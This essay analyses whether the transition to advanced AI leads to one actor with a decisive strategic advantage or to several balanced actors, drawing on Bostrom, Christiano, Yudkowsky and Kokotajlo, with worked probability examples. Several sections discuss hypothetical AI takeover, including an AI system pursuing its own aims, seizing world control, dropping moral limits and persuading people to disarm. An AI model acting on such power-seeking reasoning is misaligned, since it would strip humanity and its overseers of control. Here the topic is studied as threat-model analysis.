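# One dominant actor or several: how likely each is in the transition to advanced AI, and what the arguments show

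## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought. Many researchers expect AI systems to match people at nearly every intellectual task and then far surpass them. The transition to advanced AI is the period in which this would happen. People disagree about how power would be distributed afterward. Some expect the first actor with a sufficiently advanced system to gain the means to dominate the world. Others expect several states, companies or AI systems to stay too evenly matched for any one to dominate the rest. An actor here is anything that can pursue its own goals, whether a state, a company, a small group or an AI system.

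The idea of a single winner is older than modern AI. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the Substack writer pimpale, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on until people were far behind. In the 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky added that this process might take days or hours. According to pimpale, the idea is now in the background of much AI policy work, largely because of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States and China would race to build advanced AI once they grasped what exclusive control of it would bring.

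If one actor is likely to win lasting control, policymakers should focus most on who leads, what the leader wants and whether the leader's AI obeys. Treaties, deterrence and the rules of competition between actors matter more if several are likely to stay evenly matched.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he uses *takeoff* for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It begins when a machine is about as capable as an ordinary adult with the usual books and computers, and ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Usage has since changed. For example, pimpale uses *slow takeoff* for a span of months to years, which Bostrom would call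 moderate.

In Bostrom's definition, a project has a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) when its technology and other strengths are enough for "complete world domination". Being ahead is not enough. Nor is being able to do terrible damage, since an AI system that killed everyone and destroyed itself in the process would not dominate the world. The strength required also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from the research group AI Impacts, uses a more demanding definition, in which a DSA means enough superiority to control most of the resources of the universe.

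*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world democracy or dictatorship would qualify, as would a sufficiently powerful AI, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and whose followers enforced it on one another. A singleton may contain any number of people and organisations with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Later writers sometimes use the term more narrowly. For example, the AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* reserves "AI singleton" for an AI with decisive and lasting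 power over all humans and all other AIs.

In a *unipolar outcome*, one actor ends up in lasting control. In a *multipolar outcome*, several actors keep enough power that none controls the rest. Bostrom defines both in relation to the arrival of superintelligence. In his unipolar case, a single controlling actor, or singleton, forms before or during the transition, while in his multipolar case several superintelligent agencies are still competing after it. AI Impacts calls an outcome multipolar when no single agent controls most resources. If one country owned two thirds of all wealth but its rivals kept weapons it could not take away, no actor would control the rest, but the outcome would not be multipolar by the AI Impacts definition.

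A *multi-actor transition* is a period in which several actors hold comparable advanced AI, whatever happens afterwards. Its length depends partly on the *lead*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. It also depends on *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's discoveries by sale, publication, copying, espionage or independent rediscovery.

### From an advantage to lasting control

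The word "takeover" combines four claims: an actor gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), tries to use it, succeeds, and stays in control. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from using it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured launching a first strike or threatening one. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have ended its own monopoly and placed uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because he saw that the Soviet Union would be outvoted in the agency. This is only one case, and if the American advantage was never decisive, it is weak evidence about what the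 holder of a decisive one would do.

Bostrom also gives general reasons why humans who hold the advantage might not use it. States do not stake their whole territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold gain. Many people refuse certain acts whatever the payoff, and revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. Conspirators may also turn on each other. Suppose a hundred people hold the advantage and sixty of them could seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the remaining fifteen. Each of the hundred can foresee this, so each has some reason to leave the existing rules alone.

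An AI that is a single unified agent has no co-conspirators to fear, and it may not be as cautious as humans are. Technology can also weaken human restraint. A country that could disarm every other at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted to do so than to start a nuclear war. Bostrom concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use that advantage than the precedents suggest. For AI systems, the argument assumes that the system is a single agent, and whether it is depends on how people build it.

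In pimpale's view this separation goes too far, because a method that an actor would never use hardly counts as a DSA. The proposed definition therefore requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Whether something is a DSA then depends on who holds it. A bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity and spared an immune few might count as one for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. An estimate of the chance of a DSA in this sense already includes much of the doubt about whether it would be used, so multiplying it by a separate chance of use counts that doubt twice.

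The claim that the actor would succeed looks like the safest of the four, since Bostrom defines the advantage as sufficient for success. The actor could still fail, mostly through misjudgement. It may strike because it wrongly believes it has the advantage, or wait until its rivals have caught up. In his 2005 note, Bostrom suggests only that a singleton might be stable for ever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge.

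Some invented numbers show what the chain does to an estimate. Let the chance that some actor gains a DSA be 0.5. Given that, let the chance that it tries to use it be 0.6. Given an attempt, let the chance of success be 0.8, and given success, let the chance that control lasts be 0.7. Then:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

A 0.5 chance of a DSA becomes about a one-in-six chance of lasting control by this route. More than half of the drop comes from the question of whether the DSA is used, which lowers the figure from 0.5 to 0.3. Someone much more confident, who gave each of the last three claims a probability of 0.9, would still end up at 0.36.

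The later numbers are easy to get wrong because each applies only to the cases that got that far. Suppose the 0.6 is an average over two equally likely holders: a human organisation that would use its advantage 40% of the time and an AI system that would use it 80% of the time. Two thirds of all attempts then come from AI systems. The probabilities of success and of lasting control have to be estimated for that mix of attempts, so a figure drawn from the history of human conquerors would be a poor estimate.

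The remaining 0.832 is not the probability of a multipolar outcome either, because it includes futures in which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) never acts on it, a conquest falls apart, or nobody gains a DSA and the rivals later merge. It may also include some futures with no survivors.

### Several actors first, one later

A transition involving several actors can later lead to a single dominant one. Bostrom asks separately how many projects go through a takeoff at the same time and how many emerge so close in ability that none has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). His argument about lags addresses whether a lead of some months would be enough for a DSA. *Superintelligence* also describes ways one agency could become dominant later, even if several projects emerge from the takeoff with similar abilities.

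One way a single actor could still become dominant is through a second technological jump. Two projects might finish their takeoffs a few days apart, too close for either to win. But research would then run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than it did in human hands, so the next breakthrough might take hours, and a lead of a few days would be long. Bostrom adds that the effect cancels if espionage and other forms of diffusion speed up as much as research does. The outcome would then depend on how steep the new jump was compared with the general pace of events.

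Organisations might also grow larger. Firms and governments stay smaller than they otherwise might partly because their members have their own interests, which leads to office politics, leaks and costly supervision. Digital workers that all shared one goal would avoid many of these problems. A state could staff its police and army with copies of one loyal mind and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalty drifted. Bostrom does not claim to cover everything that affects the size of states, and he allows that some changes could favour fragmentation.

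The rivals might instead form a singleton by treaty, without any of them beating the others. An agreement on vital security matters needs someone to catch and punish cheats, and an agency strong enough to enforce it against any signatory would in effect be a singleton. But inspectors can use their access to spy, and weapons research done by digital minds may leave little physical trace. Parties can also fail to agree on how to divide a gain that all of them want, as when two people lose a deal worth a dollar because each insists on sixty cents.

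One dominant actor can also give way to several. Only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1946, but by 1949 the Soviet Union had them too.

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In the 2005 note, he judged it "more likely true than not", partly because human organisation has long been growing in scale, from bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He also argued that surveillance, lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to form, and that people might come to want one if the problems that only a singleton can solve grew pressing enough. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both grew out of world wars. As a counterargument, he noted that cryptography could make strong central control harder.

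These reasons concern the long run, because the hypothesis is only that a singleton will eventually form. It would be true if a company seized the world during a takeoff, or if a democratic world federation were founded three centuries later. Someone could consistently put 60% on the hypothesis and 5% on one actor winning during the transition. The only constraint is that the second probability cannot exceed the first. Bostrom does mention a decisive lead in AI as one plausible route to a singleton, but that claim needs separate support, because the trend from bands to nations is not evidence for it.

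### Three choices that change the answer

Any comparison of the two probabilities depends on who counts as an actor. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count only AI systems in *The Polarity Problem*, because they expect superintelligences to be so much more capable than anyone else that these systems would shape the future largely alone. They ask how likely a single surviving superintelligence is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. A government that commands a thousand obedient AI systems is one actor if we count states, but if each system pursues its own goals, there are a thousand actors. A million copies of one program are better treated as a single actor if they share one goal.

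The way of counting also affects which outcome looks better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that a tenth of such AI systems share human values. If only one system survives, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives, humanity can rely on having a minority of allies. They tentatively prefer the large population, provided the systems do not fight endless wars with human casualties. The comparison assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If developers all used the same methods, their systems might all lack human values, and a large population would then be nearly as risky as a single ruler.

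The period a forecast covers matters just as much. A forecast that stops at the end of the takeoff would leave out a merger ten years later, while one with no end date would include it, along with everything else Bostrom means by "eventually". Two people with identical expectations can therefore report very different probabilities because their forecasts cover different periods.

The last choice is how to count AI takeover and human extinction. The table counts the same 100 imagined futures in three ways. In 20 of them, one human-led actor gains lasting control, and in another 20, a single AI system does. In 15, several AI systems take control from humanity and share power among themselves. In 35, several human-led actors maintain a balance of power. In the remaining 10, humanity dies out and nobody is in control.

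| Way of counting | One dominant actor | Several actors | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any actor, human or AI | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Only futures in which humans keep control | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| AI takeover of any kind, and extinction, grouped with dominance | 65 | 35 | 0 |

Several actors are more likely than one in the first two rows. In the last row, 65 futures are listed under a single dominant actor, almost twice as many as under several, but 25 of those 65 have no single actor in control.

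## Bostrom's argument from the gap between projects

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. A project is a team and the AI it is building. The actor behind it could be a company, a state or a small group, and might later be the AI itself. His answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how much time separates the leading project from the next one. If the gap is longer than the takeoff, the leader completes its takeoff before any other project starts one.

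### How long the takeoff lasts

Bostrom admits that a fast takeoff has no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries and the Agricultural Revolution took longer still. He nevertheless thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, for reasons he gives in the book's fourth chapter. There he writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

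*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project's team, the rest of the world and the system itself. At first the system contributes almost nothing. As it gets better, money and researchers flow in, and the system does more of the work. Bostrom calls the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined the *crossover*. After that, each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one.

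He illustrates this with a small model. Suppose a constant outside effort, c, doubles the system's capability, I, every 18 months. In this model that can happen only if the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its capability, so that dI/dt = cI. Now suppose the same pattern continues after the crossover, when the system adds its own effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Mathematically, it then becomes infinite, though Bostrom notes that growth would reach physical limits first.

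The explosive result depends on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance stays constant, the same feedback produces ordinary exponential growth, and if it rises in proportion to capability, growth is only linear. Bostrom concedes that nobody knows how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level AI, and that the first such system might already need supercomputers too expensive to duplicate. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, but that a slow one "cannot be excluded". Even his explosive example takes about a year and a half after the crossover, which makes it a moderate takeoff by his definition.

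### How far apart rival projects are

Diffusion usually helps followers, because copying is easier than inventing. But Bostrom thinks a follower can fall too far behind to benefit, as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. The follower may be unable to use the leader's latest advances because it lacks the earlier ones. A leader that is itself an AI system might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, since it has no unhappy employees for a rival to bribe. However, Bostrom says in an endnote that an AI is software, which a thief could carry away on a portable memory device.

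To estimate the usual gap between projects, Bostrom lists when ten countries acquired six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important. The table shows the leader and the nearest follower in each race.

| Technology | Leader | Nearest follower | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
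| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Long-range ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom summarises the range as "a few months to a few years". Three of the six gaps are four months or less, and the other three are at least three years. The length of a gap depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but Bostrom's figure of 36 months runs to its 1955 test, in which fusion supplied most of the power. If the 1953 test counted, the gap would be about a year.

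The six races are a narrow sample. In all of them the United States and the Soviet Union were trying hard to match each other, often with the help of spies, and none of the technologies was software. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a better comparison for AI because they need no new factories. His example is two central ideas in modern cryptography, which academics discovered in 1976 and 1978 but cryptographers working for the British government had known since the early 1970s. He found it hard to identify clear gaps between large software projects, because developers release software in instalments and rival products do different things.

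Bostrom doubts that the gap between AI projects would shrink to nothing, because some teams will have better staff or luck, and a project that has backed the wrong method may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, a reader called Larks asked why a follower with access to the leader's code could not simply run it at once. Another reader later answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. Neither reason explains a delay of many months for a follower that already has the code, so the minimum gap Bostrom expects depends heavily on the leader's security.

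### What follows for each speed of takeoff

Bostrom concludes that two projects are "highly unlikely" to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. For a moderate takeoff, "it could easily go either way". In a slow takeoff, several projects would very probably go through it in parallel. The gaps in his table follow the same pattern. All six are longer than a one-week takeoff, three are longer than a one-year takeoff, and none is longer than a twenty-year takeoff.

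One project can gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's, because the distance between them can grow during the takeoff. In Bostrom's example, each takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its rival, so when the leader finishes, the rival is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. Bostrom says that this would give the leader a DSA.

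The example depends on when the crossover comes. If it came after three months instead of nine, the follower would already be three months past the crossover and improving itself when the leader finished. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The leader has only six months before the follower finishes, and Bostrom does not show here that this is long enough to disable every rival.

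### Whether the leader would use it

The reasons that might stop people from using a DSA may not stop an AI. People avoid large gambles because the first part of what they own matters to them far more than the rest. An AI might value every unit of resources equally, in which case it would stake everything it had on an 11% chance of ten times as much.

People also often obey moral prohibitions, or stop when a result is good enough, but an AI need not do either. A superintelligence might predict the results of a takeover better than people can, so uncertainty would deter it less. If a group of people controls the AI, its members could betray one another, a risk that a single unified AI does not face. Bostrom suggests, though, that the group might by then have better ways to bind itself to an agreement.

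A takeover might not need threats. Bostrom imagines a leader whose propaganda persuades most people in other countries to give up their weapons for the sake of global unity.

These arguments show that human caution might not carry over to an AI, but an AI's goals could still include limits like the ones people respect. Bostrom gives no figure for how likely the leader would be to use its advantage.

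### From conditional claims to a probability

Bostrom's claims about overlap and advantage all describe what is likely given a particular takeoff speed. To estimate the probability that one project gains a DSA, a forecaster also needs a probability for each takeoff speed and, for moderate takeoffs, a probability that the lead is long enough. In the invented example below, two forecasters agree on the chance of a DSA in each case but disagree about how likely each case is.

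| Case | Chance of a DSA in this case | Forecaster A: chance of the case | Forecaster B: chance of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Moderate takeoff, long lead | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Moderate takeoff, short lead | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives:

A: 0.475 + 0.224 + 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.728

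B: 0.0475 + 0.072 + 0.072 + 0.025 = 0.2165

So the same conditional claims lead A to 73% and B to 22%, mostly because they disagree about the speed of takeoff. If A adopted just B's view of speed, A's answer would fall to 35%. If A adopted just B's view of leads, it would fall only to 61%, because in a fast takeoff even a short lead is enough.

### Two objections from 2014

In a guest contribution to Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that new technologies usually spread to the whole world, or at least throughout a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its small size. The group also usually gains more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. Anyone who expects AI to produce a single dominant group therefore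 has to explain why AI would be different.

The main difference Christiano found in Bostrom's book was the possibility of an abrupt jump in productivity. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar effort, which he described as a modest share of world output. With a thousandfold jump, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a jump of the required size was conceivable but unlikely. A larger project would need a smaller jump, such as a hundredfold one for a budget of 100 billion dollars.

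One reader, diegocaleiro, replied that a project does not have to outproduce the world, because it could concentrate on defeating the world's armies or could steal. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which also needs soldiers and equipment. He thought governments were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with plundering everyone else. He did see one realistic route to dominance. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. This would have to come as a surprise, since otherwise other investors would buy in first.

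Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid change in capability would probably lead to a DSA, especially if it surprised most of the world. But he thought a takeoff that fast was unlikely, so he and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how likely the case in the first row of the table is.

Before the crossover, most of the improvement in a system comes from outside it, and Grace inferred that the rest of the world must be improving at a similar pace. In Bostrom's one-year example, this period is the first nine months. If the outside progress consists of published research and better chips, the follower gets it too, and may close some of the six-month gap. A secret project can keep its discoveries from rivals, but it may also lose outside help. In Bostrom's notation, the outside world's contribution to a completely isolated project is close to zero.

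Grace added that a powerful AI program need not be a single actor. Its copies could do more work than all of humanity while serving thousands of different owners, as new technologies usually do. The program would then spread everywhere without any one actor gaining a DSA.

### The dispute over takeoff speed

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the reasoning. If people can build an impressive technology now, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would have been useful too. So before anyone has an AI that could transform the world in a year, people will have weaker AI systems that transform it over several years.

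Christiano made this testable by predicting that there would be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

The test bears on dominance because the two pictures differ in what rivals would have when the most powerful systems arrive. In the fast picture, as Christiano describes it, weaker systems matter very little and "Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage". In the gradual picture, several states and companies already have AI that is nearly as good by the time anyone builds AGI, along with the wealth and weapons it has brought them.

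Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than Bostrom's, which lasts decades or centuries, as AI Impacts shows in its comparison of the two definitions. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a worked example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matched human output, it was producing about 1% as much as people did. Total output therefore nearly doubled over those four years from AI alone, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. This counts as slow by Christiano's test, although AI goes from about 1% to three quarters of the economy in five years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that it would take about three years to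 go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Both of these would be moderate takeoffs in Bostrom's terms, which he said could lead to either one dominant actor or several.

Yudkowsky replied at length in September 2021, then argued with Christiano in a live chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). They first disagreed about whether the arrival of powerful AI would show up in world output at all. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep weaker systems out of most of the economy. For example, AI might learn to design a vaccine in an hour, but design already took only a day, and approval took far longer. He therefore expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. Christiano answered that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, and that it was unlikely that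 every country would refuse to build them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether nearly finished technologies are nearly as useful. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of its effect on the world, and that no earlier cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions. Christiano had argued in his essay that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and will make such improvements as soon as they can. Yudkowsky doubted that they would find them all. He argued that the Wright brothers' airplane and the first atomic pile came from small efforts outside the main flow of spending, and that the decisive AI prototype might too. Christiano attributed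 the sudden jump in performance by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field of small teams. He did not expect this to happen in an industry that had invested trillions of dollars.

The disagreement over self-improvement is closest to Bostrom's crossover. Christiano held that AI systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky thought the interval might be a month or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 others and runs away if each produces 1.001. Alexander found the comparison weak, because any AI that can reliably improve itself at all is already above the threshold. He thought Yudkowsky needed specific evidence for a large gap between modestly helpful systems and superintelligent ones, since AI already helped researchers a little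 and nobody had seen such a gap. Alexander's objection seems right, but it counts only against a sudden jump, not against a takeoff that speeds up smoothly and ends very fast.

A smooth takeoff can still leave one project far ahead of its rival. Christiano spoke of AI research that doubles its speed in twelve months, then in six, then in three. If the intervals keep halving, they never add up to more than two years. Suppose two projects follow this curve four months apart, the gap in the satellite and missile races. Late in its twenty-fourth month, the leader has completed six doublings and the follower two, so the leader's research is running 16 times as fast. But Christiano was describing a whole field that speeds up together. If both projects use the same tools, the gap stays small, so the result depends on how much the leader keeps to itself. Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued, in *Soft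 takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), that a gradual takeoff could leave one actor dominant.

Their estimates date from 2021, when the best-known AI coding assistant was Codex, which Christiano considered "still not useful". According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky gave no number in the exchange, but he called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's condition a 69% chance, down about 4% after the debate. In a small survey of readers, the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). The two men found only one question to bet on, whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025. Alexander could not tell how it bore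 on takeoff, and advised moving only a little toward Yudkowsky if AI won.

None of these odds can be used directly in the first row of the table above, because Christiano and Bostrom classify takeoffs differently. Bostrom would call both a two-year and a four-year takeoff moderate. Christiano's test counts the four-year takeoff as slow, and the two-year takeoff as fast if no four-year doubling came before it. Someone who accepted Christiano's odds might therefore put most of the probability in the two middle rows, where the answer depends on how long the lead is.

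## Kokotajlo's argument from history and its retraction

In a moderate takeoff, whether one actor can dominate depends on whether a lead of a few months or years is long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to answer that question using history in his 2019 essay. He was replying to people who shared Christiano's view that progress would be gradual and thought that close rivals could always combine against the leader. Kokotajlo accepted gradual progress, along with Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project or AI system would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

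This was an estimate of ability, and he did not expect a human group to use that ability. He worried about an AI inside the leading project that had aims of its own. He thought people who did control their AI might hold back, or help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

AI Impacts republished the essay in September 2019. In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew its main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

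### From a 30-year lead to a 3-year lead

Kokotajlo begins the essay by claiming that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. To make "could have" more precise, he uses the Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

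Most of Kokotajlo's evidence concerns weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks a single ship of a new type could often have beaten all the old ones together. Small, advanced countries conquered sprawling empires in the colonial era. He also thinks any great power of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

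He suggests that for much of earlier history, a 30-year lead was too short to give a DSA, so the lead needed seems to shrink as progress speeds up. If 30 years was enough at the industrial pace, then 3 years should be enough at ten times that pace, and 0.3 years (under four months) at a hundred times. Leads of that length are common, as Bostrom's table of Cold War technologies shows.

The leader also has to keep its lead for a few years. The usual objection is that one project would then have to discover more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a small model in which each project either publishes its discoveries, so that everyone can use them, or hoards them. Suppose the public pool holds 10,000 discoveries, the leader has 500 secret ones and its nearest rival has 100. The leader can use 10,500 and the rival 10,100, so the leader works slightly faster than any other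 project and its hoard grows, even if the rest of the world makes most of the new discoveries.

A leading project that hoards its technology could still lose it to spies or have to sell it for money. Kokotajlo expected neither process to speed up by anything like 10 to 100 times, because both would still involve humans and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year while its parent company covered its losses, and a leading project might operate that way for about five years without selling its secrets. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but Kokotajlo thought secrets would leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project.

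Kokotajlo's illustrative scenario contains an arithmetic error. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut the lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

### Would 30 years have been enough?

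Readers of the essay first criticised the 1939 example. One wrote that Germany's army relied on trade and supply networks that did not exist in 1910, and that Tsarist Russia could not have supplied what the Soviet Union sold Germany until 1941. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, and would then have used the industry it captured. The reader doubted that the factories of 1910 could supply enough fuel and steel, and expected the tanks to run out of petrol. Kokotajlo called himself "just an armchair general" and conceded that the reader might be right.

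Germany had 280,000 tons of motor petrol in stock at the end of 1939 and used about 1.8 million tons in 1940, according to Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, an enthusiast's compilation. At that rate, the stock would have lasted about eight weeks. Germany would have brought its synthetic-fuel plants along to 1910, so the fuel objection isn't decisive, but the campaign would have had to be very short or the plants very productive.

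Better weapons may also need better soldiers. People often credit technology for the Coalition's extraordinarily low losses against Iraq in 1991. In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Stephen Biddle argued that the interaction of technology with skill was the best explanation. Winning battles may not bring control, either. The reader who doubted the 1939 example also suggested that the American invasion of Afghanistan closely matched a 30-year gap, since most of Afghanistan's serious weapons dated from the war of the 1980s. The invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

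The naval example has a different weakness. As another reader recalled the battleship era, a better design gave little lasting advantage, because every country with the shipyards switched to the new type and the race began again. Kokotajlo's conditional claim still holds, since a modern fleet could have destroyed one 30 years older, but the major naval powers never fell that far behind.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology, on average, 45 years after its invention. Leads of the length Kokotajlo had in mind were therefore common between the most advanced countries and many poorer ones, which fits the history of colonial conquest. The great powers were much closer to one another technologically and kept each other in check.

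His 30-year figure is also for large states. A reader pointed out that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, some 17 doublings away from matching it. The 30-year figure doesn't show how such a project would grow through most of those doublings. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to who can take over, since Cortés conquered Mexico from a similarly tiny base. Germany in the thought experiment is ahead in everything, but a company might have software equivalent to 30 years of progress while its factories, materials and suppliers stayed in the present.

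So the premise is plausible for a large, self-sufficient state that is ahead in every area, but the history gives little support for applying it to a company that is ahead only in software.

### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo gave up the argument because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, not because of any of these objections. In 2021 he still stood by the historical premise. The *ideas lead* is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. The *clock-time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. When everyone discovers things ten times faster, a follower makes up the same ideas lead in a tenth of the time.

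Suppose the world makes 100 useful discoveries a year and a follower gains ideas at about that pace. A 30-year lead is then 3,000 ideas. At ten times the pace, a 3-year lead is also 3,000 ideas, so the lead a project needs is the same when measured in ideas. But a project that starts three years ahead at the old pace has a lead of only 300 ideas, which a follower can cover in 0.3 years at the new pace. The essay assumed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but left the lead it has at three years.

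To stay three years ahead, the project has to grow its lead from 300 ideas to 3,000. Kokotajlo therefore compares keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff to stretching one into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. The two tasks are almost equally hard if the project makes only a small part of the world's discoveries.

That condition matters because a lead measured in clock time does not always shrink. He gives the example of two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of two projects that share nothing and learn only from themselves. Suppose each doubles its stock of ideas every year, and the leader has 2,000 ideas to the follower's 1,000, which is a lead of one year. Three years later they have 16,000 and 8,000. The gap has grown from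 1,000 ideas to 8,000, but the follower is still one year behind.

Real projects learn mostly from other people. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally and supplying 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows only slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

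In the numbers above, the leader starts with 300 secret ideas, and the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year. After a year, both projects have gained 900 public ideas and the leader has added 100 secret ones. Its lead has grown by a third, to 400 ideas, but has shrunk in clock time from three years to about five months.

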